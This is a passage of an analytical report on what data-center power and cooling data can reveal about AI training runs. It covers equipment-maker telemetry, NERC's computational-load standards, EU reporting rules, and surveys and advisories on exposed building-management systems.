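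NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced the fleet service, which Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) covered that December. NVIDIA stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software, that it could read data but not change how a chip runs, and that outsiders would be able to inspect its code.

Those are good answers to the charge of secret tracking, but they matter less to a lab worried about what NVIDIA could learn from data sent openly. A customer can check what the agent collects by reading its public code or having it write a sample of its output to a local file, but neither method lets the customer see what happens to the data once it reaches NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA also sells accelerators to competing labs and develops its own models, called Nemotron, so it has more reason than a pump maker to want to know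 when a customer starts a large run. This gives NVIDIA a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the company misuses the data.

A voluntary service would also be a weak way to enforce export controls. Someone hiding smuggled chips could simply leave the agent off.

### Fewer failures, more copies

The makers argue for sending data out mainly by saying they can spot trouble earlier than the customer can. Vertiv presents Next Predict as a replacement for scheduled maintenance, with technicians servicing parts based on their condition instead of their age. NVIDIA quotes Lambda's chief scientist, who found that Fleet Intelligence caught both active failures and early warning signs. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for failures avoided.

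Pooling data about faults is still reasonable, because serious faults are rare. If one pump in 10,000 fails in a particular way each year, a site with 100 pumps would have one such failure a century on average, while a maker monitoring 100,000 pumps would see ten a year and could learn the warning signs. This is a much stronger reason to share readings from around the time of a fault than to keep a continuous power history of every healthy rack.

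The services can also help reduce wasted power. Fleet Intelligence can alert an operator when accelerators are underused. A hundred eight-accelerator servers left idle would waste 186 kilowatts, based on the idle power that Latif and colleagues measured. But an operator could find such servers equally well with software that keeps its data on site.

Every outside service gives more people access to a data center's monitoring records. Vertiv's *Digital Services* advertises a remote team that can help monitor electrical readings down to the individual outlet, and it puts the number of critical systems monitored remotely at more than 10,000. Subcontractors may also see part of the data. Schneider Electric's *List of subprocessors for EcoStruxure™ IT* includes Twilio, which can read the contents of the alarms it delivers to customers' phones. One alarm would reveal little about a training run,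 but a series of overload warnings from the same hall might show that a large load had arrived.

The more serious problem is that an intruder in a maker's cloud might get readings from thousands of sites in the same format, whereas breaking into one lab's own monitoring system would expose only that lab's readings. Customers would have little chance of compensation. Schneider Electric's 2019 EcoStruxure terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally cap the company's total liability at one year's fee, or 25 euros if the service was free. They also forbid customers to test the service's security without permission, so a lab has to rely largely on tests that Schneider Electric commissions from outside specialists.

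A government or a party to a lawsuit could also seek data from the equipment maker instead of the lab. The same terms let Schneider Electric disclose a customer's data without consent when that is the only reasonable way to obey a court or government order. They could therefore use such an order to get a site's power history from Schneider Electric even if the site's operator had refused to hand it over.

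## Reporting to grid operators and governments

Grid companies can ask for information about a data center before they agree to connect it, without needing a court order. In North America they are starting to ask for much more, largely because groups of data centers have unexpectedly stopped drawing power.

### When data centers drop off the grid

On July 22, 2026, a fault occurred on the network of Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Protective equipment cleared the fault as expected, but data centers in the area still cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update*, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, called the drop the largest such event in its history (Howland, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, 2026).

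The servers may well have kept running throughout. A fault such as a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage on the surrounding network, and a data center's backup system can respond by moving the servers to batteries. The servers keep working, but the grid loses their demand while power plants go on generating, so frequency and voltage rise until operators reduce supply. The grid can easily absorb the loss of one building, but problems arise when dozens of buildings near the same fault have similar settings and all switch together. In July 2024, the same region lost about 1.5 gigawatts of demand this way, so the 2026 event was about two and a half times as large.

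The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid in the United States, noted a pattern of such events in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). It cited multiple disturbances that computational loads had caused or contributed to. Grid regulators use "computational loads" to mean data centers and similar electricity consumers, including cryptocurrency mines.

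The other worry, which Ko and Zhu studied, is that power swings from large training runs could set off oscillations across the grid. Texas RE oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, and its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* describes the electrical behavior of large computational loads as distinctive and at times unpredictable. A planner who wants to predict that behavior has reason to ask what the servers are for, because a training site and a web-hosting site with the same peak demand can affect the grid quite differently.

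### The May 2026 alert

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. It can also issue alerts more quickly. In 2025, it sent grid companies a questionnaire and recommendations about large loads. The answers showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. NERC followed up on May 4, 2026, with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind.

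NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the text of the alert, is addressed to the companies that plan, own and operate the grid, but not to data centers. NERC wants the planners to list the data they need and the owners of transmission lines to include that list in their connection requirements. The table shows the main items and what more someone who already had a site's power log could learn from each.

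| What planners should collect | What it would add to a power log |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest demand by season, with the schedule for expansion | How large the site will become, and when |
| Share of the load used by computing equipment, at several load levels | The PUE, which an outsider would otherwise have to assume |
| Fastest expected rise and fall in demand, in megawatts per minute | How abruptly large jobs may start and stop |
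| Battery and protection settings | Almost nothing about the workload |
| On-site generation, and when the site will use it | When the utility's meter would miss part of the load |
| What the site is for | Whether the accelerators are likely to be training |

The last item matters most for AI. NERC's examples of uses are traditional computing and storage, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining, and a site with several uses may give a percentage for each. Researchers needed high-frequency readings or data from inside the chip to tell training from inference, but a planner who followed the alert could get that information from a form.

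The percentages on the form describe the site's expected use, not its activity on a given day, but a planner could combine them with readings from the site's meter. Suppose the site in the worked example could draw 60 megawatts, and its owner had told the planner that 80% was for training. A sudden rise of 48 megawatts would match that share. The planner couldn't be certain, but would have a good idea of the run's timing, scale and type without looking for the one-second cycle. The planner still wouldn't know the chip or its utilization, so the estimate of total operations would hardly improve.

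Grid rules already require a new assessment of a facility after a "qualified change", a term defined by each planning coordinator, the organization that coordinates grid planning for an area. In its alert, NERC says the definition should cover growth in a computational load, new settings or equipment, and conversion to a significantly different application, such as a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine becoming an AI training facility. The owner of such a site would have to tell the planner about the conversion, probably well before the first training run. It is less clear whether an inference site that switched to training would count, since both uses are AI and the chips might be the same. There is a strong electrical reason to count it, because the switch could add large power swings.

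NERC also recommends that the transmission owner test a site before it opens, at full load and at no load where possible, with the computing equipment installed and running. The transmission owner should also tell the owners of affected nearby systems, such as power plants, about planned tests. A full-load test requires most of the accelerators to be in place, so people outside the utility, such as a power plant's staff, might learn when a new cluster was ready, a date that satellite images can only suggest.

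Transmission owners should install recorders at computational loads or get access to recorders already on site. The recorders should run continuously at lower resolution and switch to higher resolution when a disturbance occurs. The transmission owner would supply the recordings to planners, regional reliability bodies or NERC when they needed them to analyze an event.

NERC states that companies have no obligation to take these actions and that it won't penalize those that don't. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer a questionnaire by August 3. The questions are mostly multiple choice and concern the companies themselves, such as how much work each action would take and in which year they plan to do it. Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, expected NERC's summary for FERC this fall. The summary is therefore unlikely to list sites and their uses, and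 that information would stay with the planners who collected it.

### From an alert to binding rules

NERC started work on binding standards in March 2026. In July, FERC ordered NERC to meet its own timetable, with the first standards due by December 31 and a plan for further ones due by March 1, 2027. NERC's drafting team had little time, so it borrowed most of the language from existing standards for power plants and transmission lines. *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026) describes a strategy of settling processes first and leaving out technical details that are still changing.

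In April, NERC proposed requiring registration for sites of 20 megawatts or more, connected at 60 kilovolts or more, with over one megawatt of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. In August it raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. According to Brinckman's *NERC Computational Load Standards* (2026), NERC chose the new thresholds because they would cover 86% of the roughly 79.5 gigawatts it expects American data centers to draw by the end of 2027. Raising the size threshold to the 75 megawatts already used in Texas would have reduced coverage to 80%. The August thresholds were still in place when the standards passed their final industry ballot, as Walton reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).

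A site built solely for the 48-megawatt run in the worked example would be right at the threshold. The threshold applies to everything connected at one location, however many supply lines feed it, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the supply.

Most training runs large enough to interest a rival would take place on covered sites, but the company doing the training might not be the one that registers. NERC defines a Computational Load Owner as whoever owns and maintains the site, and a Computational Load Operator as whoever operates it. In a leased building, the landlord would probably fill at least one of these roles, and the company doing the training might fill neither. A landlord who has to report what the computers are for would have to ask its tenants. Landlords can already see how much power each tenant uses, and a reporting requirement would give them a reason to record what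 the power is used for.

### What each standard would collect

NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened three new draft standards for comment from August 19 to September 18. The descriptions here are based on Meier's summary of those drafts.

CLO-001 covers connection, studies and modeling data. The planner must ask for at least the settings that determine how a site rides through a disturbance, the amount or percentage of computing equipment, and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. Sites must update the data at least every 13 months, and after a qualified change or any change during commissioning. They must also document that the model's settings match the equipment in service. The summary lists no requirement to verify the declared use.

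The phrase "use(s) or behavior(s)" is less specific than the alert's percentages, so an owner who wanted to disclose less might describe only behavior. This may not hide much. "Demand may swing by 12 megawatts about once a second" is more useful to an engineer than "80% training", but anyone who knows how training affects power demand would learn from either that the data center is training AI models.

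CLO-002 covers the data a site must supply while it is running. Each grid operator writes its own specification of the data it needs to plan operations, monitor the grid in real time and assess its condition. One operator might ask only for total demand every few seconds, while another might also ask for battery status, on-site generation and a forecast of the next day's load. A day-ahead forecast could reveal more than meter readings, because it would show a planned run before it began. The site must also follow the operator's instructions, and the two must be able to reach each other by voice. Operators would pass the data on to other grid organizations that need it.

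CLO-003 requires several kinds of monitoring equipment. One recorder logs when each circuit breaker opens or closes, another captures the electrical detail of a fault, and a dynamic disturbance recorder tracks slower changes in the site's power. The fault and disturbance recorders go on the high-voltage side of the site's main transformer or at the common connection point, so they measure the whole site's load and can't separate one tenant's load from another's. All the recorders' clocks must be synchronized, and whoever is responsible for a recorder must hand over its data on request. The transformer's owner is responsible for the fault and disturbance recorders, so a utility that owns the transformer would have those recordings without having to request them.

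These standards were close to adoption by early December. They went to NERC's board after the final ballot, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). In August, Brinckman expected FERC to approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. The recorders would take longer, since a July draft of the schedule gave existing sites three years to install half of the monitoring equipment and until January 1, 2032 to finish.

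More reporting will probably follow. Meier describes plans for a standard under which sites would report unexpected operations, investigate the cause and work out a remedy. If a training run crashed and a site's demand fell by 40 megawatts in a second, the grid operator might ask why, and an honest answer would disclose the failed run.

### Could the new recorders recognize training?

Grid recorders could reveal training if they run continuously, because they take far more than the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs. The existing standards that NERC borrowed from, or pointed to in the alert, suggest what data the new recorders might provide.

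Fault recorders take readings extremely fast but don't keep data for long enough to capture a training iteration. NERC's *PRC-002-3*, an older standard for transmission equipment, requires 16 readings for every cycle of the grid's alternating current, or 960 a second at 60 cycles a second. Under one option, the recorder needs to keep only two cycles from before the trigger, three from after it and the final cycle of the fault, which add up to a tenth of a second. A training iteration lasts around a second.

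Only the continuous recorder matters here. A draft rule for grid facilities from ERCOT (2014), which runs most of the Texas grid, required disturbance recorders to output at least 30 readings a second. That is 15 times the detector's minimum, and enough to show the shape of each iteration as well as its timing. The recorders' clocks had to be accurate to within a microsecond, so an analyst could line up recordings from several sites and look for a single run spread across them. Chaudhary and colleagues tried this in simulation with one reading a second and got many false alarms. Faster recordings might reduce them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

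| Grid record | Detail | Would it show a one-second training cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker log | The time of each opening or closing | No |
| Fault recorder | 960 readings a second, for as little as a tenth of a second | No, the recording can be too short |
| Continuous disturbance recorder | 30 readings a second in the draft by ERCOT | Probably, unless the site smooths its power |
| Live data for the control room | About one reading a second | Sometimes |
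| Planning file | Updated at least every 13 months | No, but it may state that the site trains AI |

Continuous recording is meant to help explain grid disturbances, and the reasons for it have nothing to do with AI. In its *TAC Report* (2024), which also proposed monitoring for loads above 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts), the grid operator ERCOT complained that companies had repeatedly had no data after a disturbance because they had set their recording triggers badly. Continuous recording avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on triggers. Wind and solar farms went through the same change. NERC's *PRC-028-1 Technical Rationale* (2024) traces their monitoring requirements to a series of disturbances that investigators had struggled to explain, and CLO-003 borrows its language from PRC-028-1.

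The recordings will reveal more the longer they are kept. PRC-002-3 requires companies to be able to retrieve data for only ten days, which is enough to investigate a fault but would cover a seventh of a 70-day training run. In the alert, NERC leaves the retention period, sampling rate and triggers to be set for each facility. Storage costs won't force anyone to delete the data, since thirty readings a second come to about 2.6 million a day, or some ten megabytes for each quantity measured. A utility could keep years of them on an ordinary disk.

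For most purposes, though, a utility employee who wants to know whether a site is being used to train AI models would learn more from the planning file.

### Who holds the answers

The confidentiality terms in the alert cover what NERC receives and publishes. NERC promises to protect confidential information under its own rules, to anonymize the companies' answers before passing them to FERC, and to apply the same protection to any public report. Other organizations would hold most of the site data, which would go first to the transmission owner or planner and then to whichever operators, neighboring planners and regional bodies needed it for their own studies.

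In a region such as Northern Virginia, one grid planning department could hold the expected training share, expansion schedule and peak demand of several rival AI companies. An equipment maker's cloud may hold readings from more sites, but it wouldn't normally have each owner's statement of what the site is for. An intruder, or an employee leaking information to a hedge fund, would find the planning files easier to use than any power log.

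However, utilities have handled sensitive files about factories, military bases and power plants for decades. Engineers could also easily leave use percentages out of models that are widely shared. A neighboring planner only needs to know how the load behaves in a simulation, so the engineer who built the model doesn't have to disclose why it behaves that way.

### Sites that slow down on request

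A data center that can cut its demand when power is short is easier to connect, because the utility doesn't have to build enough capacity for every site to peak at once. Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) that some grid operators addressed this kind of flexibility in proposals they filed with FERC in November 2026.

The startup Emerald AI tested the idea in Phoenix in 2025, with Oracle, NVIDIA and the local utility, Salt River Project, among its partners. On a cluster of 256 accelerators, its software cut power by 25% for three hours while the grid was under heavy demand. The software relied on a label on each job that showed how much slowing its user would accept, from none to running at half speed. It slowed or paused jobs according to these labels until the cluster reached its power target.

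Job labels of this kind reveal more than a power reading does, but the utility only needs to know how many megawatts the site can cut, how quickly and for how long. Software inside the data center can choose which jobs to cut back. If an outside company runs that software, it learns which jobs are urgent and which can wait, so a lab would have to trust that company much as it trusts the maker of its cooling equipment. Trials may require more data sharing than routine operation does. Nebius, for example, gave its research partners rack readings.

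The amount of power a data center offers to cut on request can hint at what it is running. Training runs can usually be slowed, but people using a chatbot won't accept a three-hour delay. A site that offers to give up 30 of its 40 megawatts is therefore probably doing a lot of training or other work that can wait. If the site revises its offer every day and the figure falls from 30 megawatts to 5, a large run may have just ended. A site could avoid revealing this by offering the same modest amount all year, which would mean giving up some of the payment, or by meeting requests from batteries, which it would have to buy.

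The utility will also see how the site responds to requests to reduce power. If it requested a 25% cut in 40 megawatts of computing load, the load would fall by 10 megawatts at a known time, and the utility's meter would show how fast it fell and recovered. This may help to separate flexible from inflexible work, but well-planned responses look very similar.

### Europe's annual reports

The European Union collects far less detailed data, but from far smaller sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a threshold that four racks of GB200s would meet. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

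A 2024 regulation requires data center owners and operators to report to a European database each year. They identify the site and its operator and report the site's floor area, installed computing power, total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment. They also report water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and incoming and outgoing data traffic. These figures give the site's PUE and similar ratios for water, reused heat and renewable energy.

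The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. Under the 2024 regulation, the European Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential, on the grounds that they affect operators' commercial interests. In a country with one dominant site, the national total could nearly reveal that site's figure, but aggregation hides the figures for most sites well.

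This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires operators to make the listed information publicly available except where the law protects it as a trade or business secret. Such an exception normally requires someone to decide what qualifies, but the regulation treats all figures for every individual site as confidential, including the water use of a building with almost no competitors. Critics can also point to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that the EU has joined. It requires authorities to interpret grounds for refusal narrowly and to consider the public interest in disclosure. The operators' best reply is that the figures reveal more together than separately.

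Annual energy use reveals very little about training runs. The run in the worked example used about 81 gigawatt-hours, which equals a steady 9.2 megawatts over a year, so a reader of the annual report couldn't tell a 70-day run from slightly higher use all year. The report also wouldn't show when the run began, and it would arrive months later.

Other figures are more sensitive. Installed computing power limits how many accelerators a site can hold, although Epoch AI can already estimate this for many large sites from permits and satellite images. The energy the computing equipment used, divided by the most it could have used, shows how busy the site was. For example, a site with 40 megawatts installed that used 300 gigawatt-hours in a year would have had an average load of 86%. Satellite images can't provide the average load, and a cloud company would have good reason to hide a low one from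 its customers and investors. Data traffic might also be a clue to the type of work, since a site that uses a lot of power but exchanges little data with the outside world is more likely to be training models than serving users.

As a compromise, the Commission could publish each site's energy use, water use and PUE after a one-year delay, and withhold data on server capacity and traffic. Local residents would get most of the information they want, while rivals would learn almost nothing useful about any particular model.

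### The case for disclosure

The strength of the public's claim to this information depends on who would use it and for what, and the claim is strongest for grid operators. A sudden loss of 3.8 gigawatts endangers everyone connected to the grid, including hospitals and households that have no dealings with an AI company. Engineers can't prepare for that without knowing how the sites behave, and often only the owners can tell them. A lab may want to hide the date of its next training run, but that is a poor reason to increase the risk of a blackout.

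Data centers also impose costs on people who never agreed to bear them. According to Brinckman's account of NERC's figures, American data centers draw about 41.8 gigawatts, and another 37.7 gigawatts are due by the end of 2027. Meeting this demand requires new power lines and plants, and other customers may pay for part of them. Residents asked to accept a new site can reasonably want to know how much power and water the last one used. National averages don't include that figure, and a company's sustainability report usually combines all its sites.

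Reporting could also help governments check compliance with rules on large training runs, which they mostly depend on companies to declare. A company can leave a run out of a report more easily than it can hide the power use, which is why Kimpson and colleagues looked for a way to detect training from outside. NERC's files could support such checks, although NERC didn't design them for this. If an owner had declared that a site was only for inference and the recorder showed a strong one-second cycle in power use for weeks, an official with lawful access to both the declaration and the recordings would have grounds to ask questions. The test is imperfect, but it would give most governments more evidence than they have now.

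Grid operators, residents and AI inspectors need different data. Grid operators need detailed readings, some of them live, but don't need to publish them. Residents need annual figures for a named site, not 30 readings a second. An AI inspector needs records that the data center operator can't alter. The main risk to a lab comes from sending everyone the most detailed version. A utility would do this if it copied a planning file, including its training percentages, to every organization that asked for a model of the load.

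## Monitoring systems found exposed or broken into

Landlords, equipment makers and utilities get facility data with the operator's knowledge. An intruder can also get it by finding a building system that accepts connections from anyone on the internet, or by breaking into a computer on the same network as the building system. Security researchers have documented many such weaknesses, mostly because they worry that someone will switch off the cooling. There is far less evidence on whether anyone has used one to read the meters.

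### A Google office in Sydney

In 2013, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle of the security firm Cylance reached the building management system (BMS) of Wharf 7, Google's office in Sydney. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers hack Google’s Australian office building*, they found it while scanning the internet for vulnerable control systems of every kind, without targeting Google.

The office used Tridium's Niagara AX, a platform that connects equipment from different manufacturers to one web interface. Tridium had issued patches for the platform's flaws the year before, but iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* reports that the Sydney system didn't have them. Rios and McCorkle obtained the administrator password. Softpedia's *Unpatched Building Management System Exposes Google's Wharf 7 HQ to Hackers* reports that they could then view building blueprints,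 diagrams of the water pipes, and alarms. Threatpost adds that the device had access to the air conditioning and that about 25,000 similarly vulnerable systems were facing the internet at the time. The researchers changed nothing, though McCorkle said they could have taken over the operating system.

Wharf 7 was an office, so its panels would have revealed nothing about AI. In a liquid-cooled data center, the same kind of panel could show coolant flow and temperatures, which are enough to estimate the computing load.

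Google replied, in a *Wired* article that ControlTrends reposted, that the system had its own dedicated line and no connection to the corporate network. That separation would have kept an intruder away from Google's other computers, but it did not hide the building's data, because the building system was on the internet.

An outside integrator, a contractor that installs and connects control systems, appears to have set up the system. On September 23, 2026, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a fact sheet on the risks of working with integrators, according to a notice on CERT@VDE, a German site for industrial security warnings.

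### What Claroty counted inside data centers

The largest recent survey, *State of CPS Security*, comes from Claroty, which sells software for finding and protecting industrial equipment on a customer's network. The survey covers 750,805 devices, about 290,000 of them ordinary IT equipment. The July 29 announcement (Claroty, 2026) describes the sample only as coming from "the world's biggest data center facilities", without giving the number of sites or explaining how Claroty chose them. The devices probably belong to Claroty's customers, who may be more careful about security than most operators, or may have bought the software because they had a problem.

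Claroty found that 88% of 66,395 BMS devices communicate over insecure protocols and 40% run outdated firmware (the software built into a device). The most common of these protocols is BACnet, which 42% of the devices use. According to Claroty, BACnet and the older Modbus have neither encryption nor authentication. Anyone who can capture the network traffic can therefore read the messages, and anyone who can reach a device can request its readings or send it commands.

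The 88% counts devices that use an insecure protocol, even if they are on a completely isolated network that outsiders can't reach. The figures for how many devices an intruder could reach are much lower.

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed to the internet | One hop away | What its readings can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 | Load on a supply line, generator or rack |
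| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 | Load of individual racks |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 | Heat leaving a room or hall |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 | Many of these readings in one place |

A device is "one hop away" if it communicates with a system that has a risky connection to the internet. An intruder would have to break into that system first. The share of devices one hop away is highest among PDUs, at 41%. Someone trying to find out which racks a training run occupies would also look at the PDUs.

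Claroty's table of exposed devices includes 39,335 BMS devices, while its protocol figures cover 66,395, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The report also counts devices instead of buildings, so a site with 500 controllers affects the percentages 500 times as much as a site with one. The survey therefore can't show what share of data centers have an opening, though a spy interested in one lab needs only one at the right site.

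An intruder inside the network could easily read most of the power meters, since 82% of them use insecure protocols, mainly Modbus. An intruder who only listened would get readings as often as the operator's software requests them, perhaps every five or ten minutes. Sending requests to the meters could produce more frequent readings, and might give the intruder a more detailed record than the operator keeps, but the operator could notice the extra requests. A meter that averages power over a full second would also hide most of a one-second training cycle.

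### A Russian survey with the same sample

In August, the Russian security company Informzashchita presented what was apparently a second survey. ServerNews' *Более трети систем управления инфраструктурой российских ЦОД работают на уязвимом ПО* (2026) reports that 34% of BMS devices ran outdated firmware and 84% used insecure protocols. The headline applies the result to Russian data centers.

The sample was 66,395 devices, the same number as in Claroty's report two weeks earlier. Three other figures also match: about 800 devices with flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, 42% using BACnet, and 14% one hop from a system with an outside connection. Independent surveys would almost never agree this closely.

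The figures that differ are all slightly lower than Claroty's. The figure for outdated firmware is 34% instead of 40%, and the one for insecure protocols is 84% instead of 88%. ServerNews also mentions an earlier study in which 72% of companies had building systems with known vulnerabilities. Security Magazine (2025) reports a similar figure, 75%, from Claroty's 2025 survey. ServerNews doesn't explain the changes, but Informzashchita probably reused Claroty's data, so these figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation or as evidence about Russia in particular.

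The 75% is the share of organizations with at least one building system containing a flaw that attackers have exploited elsewhere. In Claroty's 2026 data, only about 1% of BMS devices had such a flaw. Both figures can be right, because an organization with hundreds of devices counts toward the 75% even if only one has such a flaw. Claroty and Informzashchita both sell protection against the problems they describe, so it is worth checking how they arrived at their headline percentages, but this is not a reason to dismiss the device counts.

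### What is visible without breaking in

*An Invisible Attack Surface*, from another security vendor, TrendAI, describes a search for control equipment within a kilometer of 1,063 American data centers. The researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They started with 73,847 records and filtered out decoys, web servers and other false matches, which left 6,300 results from 3,991 internet addresses.

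Many of these devices give out information without a login. TrendAI found firmware versions, equipment counts, the names of maintenance contacts, and zone names such as "Server Room 3-East". An intruder could use a zone name to work out which of a thousand temperature readings to watch, although the name alone reveals nothing about computing.

The study can't show how many of the devices belong to data centers. Internet providers often register a block of addresses to a city center or regional office, and the 6,300 results fall on just 82 points on the map. Many of the devices could therefore be miles from their mapped location, running the air conditioning in an office. TrendAI considers 16 of them stronger evidence because they come from Vertiv and its Liebert brand, which specialize in data center power and cooling. Another 70 are energy monitors with a serious flaw and no patch. Energy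 monitors hold records that could reveal a training run, but these 70 could be in any kind of building.

The same problem weakens TrendAI's most striking result. Of the data centers first permitted in 2021 or later, 13.1% had exposed equipment nearby, compared with 4.9% of those first permitted before 2010. TrendAI suggests that companies building quickly for AI may be careless about security. That is possible, but the newer sites may instead be closer to the points where providers register their addresses.

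### Flaws in monitoring software and power equipment

Official advisories are better evidence about particular products. CISA's *Sunbird DCIM dcTrack and Power IQ* (2025) covers two flaws that could let an attacker gain unauthorized access or steal credentials. One could give an attacker control of the database. Power IQ collects rack power readings, and dcTrack tracks a data center's equipment.

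A DCIM database is far more useful than a single meter to someone trying to measure a training run. It may hold summaries going back years, and an equipment inventory could identify the accelerators in each rack, so an intruder wouldn't have to guess which chips it contains.

These flaws seem moderately dangerous. Both are rated medium severity under the older of the two scoring systems that CISA uses, because an attacker would already need privileged access. Sunbird has released fixes, and CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published the advisory in December 2025.

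CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, from May 2025, describes flaws in cards that connect power and cooling equipment to a network. An attacker could disable a card or run their own software on it, and CISA rated the flaws' severity at up to 9.3 out of 10. The advisory doesn't discuss theft of readings, but someone who can run software on the card of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) could probably also read the UPS's load, which may include all the servers in a hall.

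Such advisories appear regularly. On May 12, CISA (2026) listed seven, including one about a network card for ABB's PowerValue UPSs.

### Reading data and controlling equipment

Well-designed software grants permission to read a coolant temperature separately from permission to change it, so someone with a stolen dashboard login might see every rack's power use without being able to switch anything off. With Modbus or BACnet, anyone who can read from a device can often also control it, because reading and writing are different commands sent to the same device and neither needs a password.

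*Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes attacks on the refrigeration systems of several hundred French supermarkets during the night of October 11, 2026. The attackers remotely changed temperature and defrosting settings, which made systems malfunction and caused some stores to lose stock. After further incidents in at least seven other countries, two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility on November 4, though nobody had yet proved they did it.

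Those attacks were obvious, and the groups that claimed them wanted attention. If the intruders had only recorded temperatures, the food would have stayed cold and the stores might never have noticed the break-in.

A data center operator would have similar trouble noticing an intruder who only reads data. Monitoring software requests the same values all day, so a few more requests don't look unusual. If a meter doesn't require a login, its log, if it keeps one, can show at most which network address sent the request, not a user name. If the intruder uses an employee's password to copy readings from a dashboard, the meters receive no extra requests.

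Uptime Institute's *DCIM vulnerabilities escalate threat of cyberattacks* (2025) notes that DCIM sits between the IT and facilities teams, where responsibility for security can be unclear. It describes criminals as wanting either to disrupt operations or to use the facility network to get into corporate systems. Criminals trying to reach corporate systems would not be after the power readings themselves.

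News coverage focuses on shutdowns. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards* reports flaws that Claroty found in Vertiv and Trane products and that the manufacturers helped fix before publication. The article warns of servers losing power and halls overheating. Its headline mentions hackers targeting data center equipment, but it describes no actual break-in. SecurityWeek likewise presents the Vertiv flaws as a way to launch disruptive attacks. This focus makes sense for most operators, since an hour of downtime can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but for a lab with an unannounced model, exposed monitoring data could also reveal its AI workloads.

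In CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of the security firm InfraShield recommends data diodes, devices that let readings flow out of the control network but physically block anything from coming back in. A diode would probably have stopped the supermarket attackers from changing settings over that connection, but it wouldn't protect the readings once they reach an office network or a cloud service, where more people can copy them.

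### The evidence on actual theft

One reported incident involves the kind of data that could reveal AI workloads. Claroty recounts an April 2026 report by Vecert, a threat intelligence company, that the Russian hacktivist group Killnet had attacked a French data center called STOR and Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power systems. According to Vecert, the attackers took "energy and monitoring data". They also claimed access to 120,000 UPSs on 6,000 networks, and Claroty reproduces their images of screens showing the status and location of equipment.

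Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed the theft, and hacktivist groups have a reason to exaggerate. Even if the whole claim is true, Claroty's account doesn't mention AI accelerators at these sites or any attempt to work out what the servers were computing. The group was advertising its reach, and Vecert saw the danger as a threat to the power supply.

None of these surveys, advisories and news reports describes anyone stealing facility data and using it to infer AI workloads. But Claroty and TrendAI were counting weak points, CISA was describing flaws, and most of the journalists were writing about outages, so none of them was looking for such a case. A more thorough search of court cases and incident reports might find one.

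The less often such thefts become public, the less the lack of a known case should reassure a lab. If, to use invented numbers, victims notice one quiet theft in five and one in five of those becomes public, then only 4% of thefts become public. The chance that none was public would be about two-thirds if there had been ten thefts, and about 2% if there had been a hundred. Under assumptions like these, the lack of a known case is decent evidence against widespread theft but very weak evidence against a few carefully chosen thefts.

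Victims would have little reason to disclose the theft of a power log. Breach disclosure laws mostly concern personal data or serious disruption, and such a theft involves neither. A lab that announced the theft would also confirm that the log was worth stealing. The thief would have even more reason to keep quiet, because a rival or an investor gains from knowing about a training run only while others don't. The Sydney case became public because the people who got in were researchers who wanted to publish.

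The lack of reports also has innocent explanations. Estimating a run from power data takes some expertise and gives only a rough answer, and anyone can legally estimate a large site's capacity from satellite images and permits. An intruder skilled enough to get deep into a lab's systems would probably prefer the model's weights or an internal schedule to coolant temperature records.

The absence of a case can't show that existing protections work, because there would also be no case if nobody had tried. It also isn't evidence about people who don't need to break in. For example, a landlord's account manager could use an ordinary login to check a tenant's load graph, then mention a jump in load to a friend at an investment fund, and no security survey would count that as a breach.

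## Security standards: who may read facility data

A landlord's account manager may use an ordinary login to open a tenant's load graph unless a rule forbids it. Security standards are the natural place for such a rule. Two drafts specifically for AI data centers came out in 2026, but neither specifies who may read a building's power and cooling data. Older guidance on operational technology (OT) comes closer to doing so.

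### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale that the research organization RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a lab would have to start preparing now to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker has the resources of a leading state and can devote years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts to one operation.

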